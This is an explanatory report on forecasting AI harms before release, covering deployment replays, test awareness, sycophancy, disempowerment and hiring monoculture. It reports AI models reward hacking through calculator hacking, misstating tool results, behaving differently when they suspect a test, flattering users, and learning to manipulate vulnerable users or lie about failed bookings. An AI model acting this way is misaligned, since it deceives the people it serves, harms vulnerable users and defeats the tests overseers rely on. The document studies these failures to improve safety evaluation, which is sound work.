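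OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), an announcement for general readers, reports that the typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of model and category, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. This correlation makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times more common than others, and the previous model's rates already show which ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that the previous model's rates stay the same.

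The main statistical test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count. If K of N answers show a behaviour and the forecast rate was p, the penalty is

−[K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The replay scored better than the assumption of no change on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the test gives no reason to prefer it.

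The replay did better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. They had also filed one set of their own forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, improved the simulation afterwards, and filed a second set the day before they looked at the data. The first set, the only one made entirely before the release, did not significantly beat either rival (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

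This table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
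| Stating facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay gave clear warning that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tool use three times as often as GPT-5.2, but no warning that it would encourage emotional reliance more than twice as often. Eight of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content were too low, which is more dangerous than too high when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

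Williams and colleagues point out that replay predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because their rates changed.

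### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, behaviour that earns reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. Calculator hacking arose unintentionally with GPT-5.1.

Calculator hacking provides the best evidence that a replay can reveal an unforeseen problem. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of replayed conversations would have detected it before GPT-5.1's release. But they established this after the release, and the behaviour was unusually common. It was also the only new kind of misalignment they know of in these releases, so the search has had only one chance to find one.

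For a later model, GPT-5.4, the replay predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall by 85%. The rate instead tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, the researchers ran a second replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations. Call the resulting rate the self-replay rate. The error then splits into two parts:

forecast / actual = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / actual)

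The first ratio isolates the effect of changed traffic by comparing the same model in the same test environment on old and new conversations. The second isolates the effect of an unrealistic environment by comparing the same model on the same kind of traffic inside and outside the test. The two errors can cancel out. If the forecast is 10, the self-replay rate is 5 and the actual rate is 10, the forecast matches the actual rate even though each ratio is off by a factor of two.

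For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. If the environment had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so changed traffic can't explain most of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they have since fixed.

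If so, the error should be easier to fix than one caused by unpredictable users, but confirming the fix will require another blind forecast. OpenAI had already used the method for its next model, GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes the method as "still experimental" and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI also suspected that stripping personal details from conversations had made some answers look like fabrications when they weren't.

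Replays are harder when the model is an agent that edits files or sends requests over a network, because giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to online services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When asked to pick the real session out of a pair, a model chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%. The simulation is convincing, at least to a model, but the study doesn't compare forecasts for a new agent with what that agent later did.

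### Why models recognise tests

A safety test underestimates how often a model misbehaves if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this suspicion has already influenced alignment test results. Training can also make such suspicions more common. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which signs of test awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one.

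Many tests are easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation was a test or real use, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of each kind of ordinary test. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called "solution.py". It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

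Replayed conversations lack most of the signs that mark a conversation as a test, because real people wrote the messages. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real use. The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. On every measure, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

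In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier answers, and a capable one might notice that the style isn't its own. The experiment doesn't rule this out, and the risk could grow as models improve.

Other developers can make this comparison without replays. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so on prompts from real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass its safety training, where the model sometimes pointed out what the user was doing.

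Some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which companies probably don't yet use these models. A model that knew this could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. Replays avoid this problem only because they use requests people already make, so they help little with dangers that depend on new uses.

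### What a replay leaves out

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, the coding product Codex, and other companies' software that uses the model through OpenAI's API. These gaps matter a great deal for detecting unfair treatment, because the sample would not include a recruiter who uploads a stack of CVs or a firm whose software uses the model to rank applicants.

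Even within ChatGPT, people may use a new model differently, so the queries it receives may differ from those it was tested on, which is called a distribution shift. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, which suggests using the most recent conversations available. OpenAI was also changing its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of the variation. The four models were fairly similar products, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

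The replay also generates only one new answer per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But the older model's answers influenced every conversation in the sample. If the candidate tends to flatter people until they confide in it, few of the sampled conversations will already have developed that way, and the replay can't show how they would continue. It is even less suited to harms that build up over many conversations.

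Long tasks pose a similar problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. Limited internal use of one long-horizon model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

A replay of any length can miss rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A harm that affects only a group sending 1% of all messages could occur in nearly one in 2,000 of that group's messages and still be below that limit.

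Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour expected to appear ten times could by chance appear fewer, so they could rule out new kinds only at rates above roughly one in 35,000. Even that limit depends on their assumption about the search, and the single success with calculator hacking is weak evidence for it.

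### Replays by outsiders

Researchers without access to a company's private conversations can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in exchange for sharing what they wrote. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final answers for 100,000 of these conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in actual use.

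Estimates from replaying WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They give a rough picture of which problems are common, but are too unreliable to determine which of two similar models is safer.

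In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked more closely at the WildChat results and added two more OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65. Replaying old conversations can reveal faults specific to a new model. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the replays at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the messages.

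Forecasts were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools. By one measure, their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. WildChat contains little work involving agents and tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and a grader may need it to tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for answers that conceal uncertainty.

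Anyone who can query several companies' models can compare them by replaying public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag answers that appeared misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, the replay and Petri rankings were nearly identical.

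That agreement is encouraging, but nobody has checked these forecasts against the other three companies' private data. The judge was an OpenAI model and might be biased towards that company's models. Repeating the exercise with o3 hardly changed the order, but this is weak reassurance because o3 is an OpenAI model too.

Some outsiders can now get more access to the private evidence. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce agreed to send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

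### Unequal treatment between groups

None of the 20 categories measures whether a model treats one group worse than another. The hate category comes closest, but it covers only answers that are abusive or demeaning in themselves. The grader reads one conversation at a time and labels only the final answer, so it cannot compare the model's answers across groups.

Suppose a model suggests a career in management to 60% of the men who ask for advice and 50% of the women. Every answer is polite and sensible, and the grader flags none of them. The forecast rate of misbehaviour and the rate measured after release are both zero, so the forecast counts as perfectly accurate even though the harm went unnoticed.

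The forecasts also average over all users, so they don't show who gets the answers that the grader does flag. To find out, OpenAI would have to calculate the rates separately by language, dialect or some other sign of who is asking. Outsiders could start with WildChat, which records each user's country and state.

OpenAI does test separately for one kind of disparity. A user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale". Another model compares the answers for male and female names and rates any harmful stereotypes in the differences. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because they drew biased answers from an earlier model. To estimate bias in normal use, OpenAI divides the result by ten, reasoning that the prompts are about ten times harder than usual. It found GPT-5.5 about as biased on this test as GPT-5.1.

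A replay could replace that rough conversion with a measurement. The developer would copy each sampled conversation, change only the user's name or dialect, and have a grader compare the candidate's answers to the two versions. Hofmann and colleagues made this kind of comparison with tweets in two dialects, but a replay would use requests people actually make. If names had been removed to protect privacy, the developer would have to insert invented ones. It would also need to compare pairs of answers to the same unchanged conversation, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice and some of the differences would otherwise be mistaken for prejudice.

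## Harms that arise only when many people use a model

Replaying one person's requests can show how a new model would answer them, but not what happens when millions of people's reactions shape the next round of training, when somebody confides in a chatbot every night for a year, or when most employers in an industry screen applicants with the same software. Each answer may look acceptable in such cases, because the harm comes from the answers' combined effect. Forecasting that harm requires predicting how people and organisations will behave around the model as well as what the model will write.

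### Training on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT‑4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the release:

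- Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- It had given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery.
- None of the tests it ran before a release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

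OpenAI trusted the user trial over the testers' unease. It now calls that the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can combine like this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, training favours the flattering answer when

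0.6(1 − w) + 0.95w > 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w

which means when w is above 0.4. If w starts at 0.3, a change that raises it to 0.37 does nothing visible. Two such changes raise it to 0.44, and the model learns to flatter.

The forecast failed because OpenAI assumed that people's approval during a short trial would show whether the model was good for them. A bigger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. But ordinary testing could probably have caught the problem, because the flattery was visible in single answers. Researchers had published sycophancy tests by 2023, and more capable models were already known to score worse on them. Mass use made the harm widespread and supplied the ratings that helped cause it.

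Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and trained it further in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another model supplied the users' ratings, and training made highly rated behaviour more likely.

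In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs or violence. The descriptions of 2% of the users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving sound advice to nearly everyone else.

A model can raise its average score by treating a group of users differently, even when the group is tiny. Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice and 2% prefer encouragement, and each user gives 1 point for the kind of answer they prefer and 0 for the other. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98, giving everyone encouragement averages 0.02, and giving each group what it prefers averages 1.00. Training pushes the model towards the extra 0.02 as it would towards any other gain.

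Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original, probably because nothing in the test questions suggests a vulnerable user, so they never trigger the behaviour. Relying on these tests means assuming that a model will treat the people in a test like the people outside it, and here that assumption failed.

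Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which did little or backfired in some settings. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's test scores. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training sometimes helped. But in one setting, where the model had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, it stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

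All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does so. The researchers reply that it can happen even if only a small share of real users rate answers this way, which seems plausible. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

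Replaying real conversations should work better here than a standard test because they contain the cues. If 2% of the people in a sample of 1,000 therapy-like conversations are vulnerable, about 20 of the new answers should be harmful. An AI judge in the study could detect open encouragement of drug use, but it often missed the subtler steering in the booking conversations.

### Harm that builds up over many conversations

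In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. It gave percentages but no user count. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. That gives the following numbers of people:

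| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The first two rows also aren't counts of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Any population this large includes many people in crisis, and OpenAI had no comparison group of similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

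OpenAI acknowledges that small measurement errors also matter a lot at these rates. If its software wrongly flagged 2 in every 10,000 users as possibly psychotic or manic, 160,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms.

The figures are more useful for estimating how many people a bad answer could hurt. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65% to 80%. On a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the share of satisfactory answers rose from 27% to 92%. These scores depend on judgements that experts disagreed about, with pairs of clinicians reaching the same verdict on an answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

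Before this, OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models covered suicide and self-harm, but not emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies. It then added tests for both. But having a test for a harm doesn't guarantee a good forecast. OpenAI's replay for GPT-5.4 still greatly underestimated how often the model would encourage emotional reliance.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines a broader kind of harm it calls disempowerment, in which using a chatbot leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without researchers reading any of them. The classifiers mostly looked for the potential for disempowerment, because a conversation rarely shows what the person did next.

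The model had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Usually the model agreed with a belief the user already held rather than inventing one. For example, it confirmed a user's theory that relatives and intelligence agencies were stalking them, and the user built on each confirmation. Most of these conversations grew worse over time, so a tester who read only the first few answers could easily miss the problem.

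About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. An unchanged model can therefore do more of this harm if it becomes popular with a new kind of user.

Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, people had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted, and many of them regretted it. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always mention it in a later conversation.

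The largest gap in the evidence is that Sharma and colleagues could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. Suppose everybody has one conversation a day, and 0.076% of conversations are severe. If chance alone decides which ones, about 24% of users will have at least one in a year:

1 − (1 − 0.00076)^365 ≈ 0.24

If the same people are affected every day, the harm falls repeatedly on one user in 1,300. The rate per conversation is the same as it would be if different people were affected each day, but the repeated harm is probably much more dangerous for the people concerned. A forecast that multiplies a rate by a number of conversations can't distinguish the two cases, because it assumes that a conversation does the same damage whatever came before it.

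The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The sharp rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took several months, so the release alone doesn't seem to explain it. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. Anthropic couldn't determine from the year of data whether the increase came from a change in the model or in its users.

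Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted against their own values. A company that trained directly on such ratings would risk repeating the GPT-4o episode in a form that is harder to notice. Anthropic's own reward model, which scores answers during training, did better. In a test on 360 invented conversations, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

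### When every employer rejects the same person

Kyle Behm was repeatedly turned down for jobs. He later learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses his case as an example of what can go wrong when many firms rely on one system. A wrong rejection that would be a nuisance at one firm can keep someone out of work when every firm repeats it.

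Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure compares how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

H = (share of people whom every model fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k models. Independent errors would give a value of 1, and a higher value means the models tend to fail the same people.

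Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If they share one model that gives everyone the same verdict each time, it is 30%. Many real cases will lie in between, as in the middle row of this table:

| How the employers' errors are related | Each employer's error rate | Good applicants rejected by all ten | H |
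|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 0.0006% | 1 |
| Each employer wrongly rejects a fifth of applicants 80% of the time and the rest 17.5% of the time | 30% | 2.1% | About 3,600 |
| One shared model | 30% | 30% | About 51,000 |

An inspector who tested each employer's software separately would report a 30% error rate in all three cases. To predict how many people will be rejected by every employer, a forecaster has to know how often the errors affect the same people.

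Commercial systems fail the same people more often than chance predicts. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined three systems for each of three tasks, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on eleven datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems made errors on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings. Instead, all three failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many.

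Some of these recordings may be difficult, in which case shared technology didn't cause the failures. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model can be easy for another or for a person. For example, they had no trouble labelling the images of facial expressions that every system got wrong. Someone whom one voice assistant can't understand can buy another, but that doesn't help if none of them can understand the person, whatever the cause.

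Their most important result for forecasting is that when a system improves, it is less likely to correct the errors that every other system also makes. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for judging whether a text is positive or negative corrected 303 of its errors on one dataset, but none of them were on texts that the two rival systems had also got wrong. Across all the improvements they studied, cases that every other system failed made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. A forecaster who expects the number of people failed by every system to fall as fast as the average error rate will therefore be too optimistic.

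They also compared skin-disease models with dermatologists. The models' right and wrong answers coincided more on images of darker skin, while the dermatologists' agreement didn't depend on skin tone. (The dermatologists' results were more alike overall, so shared failures are not peculiar to machines.)

Models may fail the same people because they share components such as training data. Bommasani and colleagues tested this explanation in 2022 by training models to make several predictions about the same people, using German credit records and American census data. They trained the models either all on the same records or each on its own random sample. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, although error rates were almost the same in both cases. Dataset size had no consistent effect, so the results don't provide a scaling curve for forecasting this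 harm.

Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. With photographs of faces, failures overlapped less among models built on OpenAI's CLIP than among models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. With text, failures overlapped most when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small component on top. A forecaster therefore can't predict how many people will be shut out just by counting the products built on one model.

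The systems' failures also overlapped more at the level of individuals than at the level of racial groups, for which H was often close to 1. A test that compares only average results for each race can miss people whom every system fails.

Language models from different companies have much in common too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are strongly correlated. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the stage of training at which models' hiring decisions converge. They gave ten open models from ten developers a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked which candidate to interview. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age, without changing the qualifications.

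A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival in most trials. If each model chose at random, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

Most of that increase came from better matching of qualifications to the job, not from prejudice. After post-training, the models agreed more often on which candidate was weaker and so should lose. But age made a difference that qualifications can't explain. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to call back an older candidate, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. A developer that checked only its own model might consider a bias of that size tolerable, without knowing that most of its competitors' models had shifted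 the same way.

The models tended to favour Black candidates and women slightly, so a forecaster who relied on the history of discrimination would have predicted bias against the wrong groups. Bone and colleagues used short, artificial profiles and made the models choose between two people, a format that has exaggerated bias in other tests. Real hiring systems may behave differently.

Some of these outcomes may not be harms. If 100 people apply for 60 jobs, 40 will go without however varied the employers' software is, so monoculture may change who is left out without changing how many. Some people also deserve to be rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues accept that whether such outcomes are wrong depends on the circumstances.

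Still, the objection doesn't excuse errors, and shared software can also make hiring worse for employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one firm. If one firm misjudges a strong candidate, a rival with a different method may hire them, but rivals that share the method will reject them too.

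### A vendor whose average looked fair

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. It used largely the same games for each client but trained a separate model to tell that client's current employees from random people in pymetrics' database. It then used the model to decide which applicants to recommend.

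The company tried to remove bias from every model before release, and its researchers published overall results that would not prompt an investigation under American guidelines. Those guidelines call for scrutiny when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overall result from records of about 4 million applications made from 2018 to 2022. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

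They then checked each position separately, as the guidelines intend. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% fell below the four-fifths threshold for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. These positions drew 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

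The overall figure had hidden the problem because positions that favoured a group offset positions that disadvantaged it. This repeats the mistake of trusting an average, this time one taken across employers. A forecast that the software would be fair overall was correct, but it did not help Black applicants for the affected jobs.

The records also show that the software rejected some people from every position they applied for. Among applicants to four positions, it rejected 10% from all four, compared with about 3% if every position had independently rejected the average 41.8%. Among applicants to ten positions, it rejected 4% from all ten, compared with 0.02% by the same calculation. The positions these people chose may have been harder to get than average, but the observed rates also exceeded a baseline that accounted for each position's own rejection rate.

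For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which probably didn't share one screening vendor. These companies' rejections were no more clustered than expected by chance. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of jobs and what counts as success, so the comparison is evidence, but not proof, that the shared vendor caused the clustering.

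In a simulation by Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its hiring models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But applicants would have to try 25 positions for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

Regulation has been slow to address these harms. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but its guidance lets vendors pool data from many employers, and this pooling hid the disparities. A 2025 federal executive order has also put the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule under scrutiny.

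### Can staged release and monitoring replace forecasting?

If these harms are hard to predict, a company could release a model to a few people first, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. The GPT-4o episode is the best argument for this approach. OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from its monitoring, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week and gave a better description of the fault than any forecasting method could have.

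OpenAI had already tried the model on a small group, and the reassuring results made matters worse. A staged release helps only if the company measures the right thing. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and that it may add an earlier trial in which volunteers give direct feedback.

Harms that develop slowly are also difficult to catch this way. Suppose a company gives a new model to 1% of its 500 million users for a week. If the model harms 0.07% of people within days, about 3,500 people in the trial will be affected, which is enough to notice if someone is looking. If the harm takes three months of daily use to develop, the trial will end before the harm appears. Monitoring users for longer requires keeping records for longer, which conflicts with privacy. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations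 for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend using rated conversations, which aren't typical.

When a harm comes from the combined decisions of many organisations, there may be nobody who can monitor it. An employer knows that it rejected an applicant, but not that nine other employers did too. The pymetrics study was possible because one vendor held the records for 156 employers and gave researchers temporary access. Even that vendor couldn't see how a competitor's software assessed the same applicants. Bone and colleagues argue that a central regulator should measure how far different firms' biases overlap. This seems to be the only way to get such data routinely.

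Monitoring is weakest where nobody records group membership, because the overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a minority group. Partial records allow disparities to be detected, but slowly. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to check for disparities affecting Black applicants. Suppose a new position recommends 58% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio below the four-fifths threshold. With the same mix of applicants and gaps in the records, about 1,700 people would have to apply before the difference had an even chance of being statistically significant. By then, about 150 Black applicants would have been screened, and about 21 fewer of them recommended than at the white rate. If every applicant's race were recorded,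 about 700 applicants would be enough.

These figures assume that people who state their race are typical of those who don't, which nobody can check from the same records. A company that never asks about race will also never find a racial disparity, and may wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

If a harm appears quickly, shows up in the company's records and can be undone, the company can monitor for it instead of forecasting how often it will occur. But the company still needs to forecast which harms to look for. OpenAI could have noticed sycophancy in the conversations from its trial, but it was counting thumbs-up ratings instead of looking for sycophancy.
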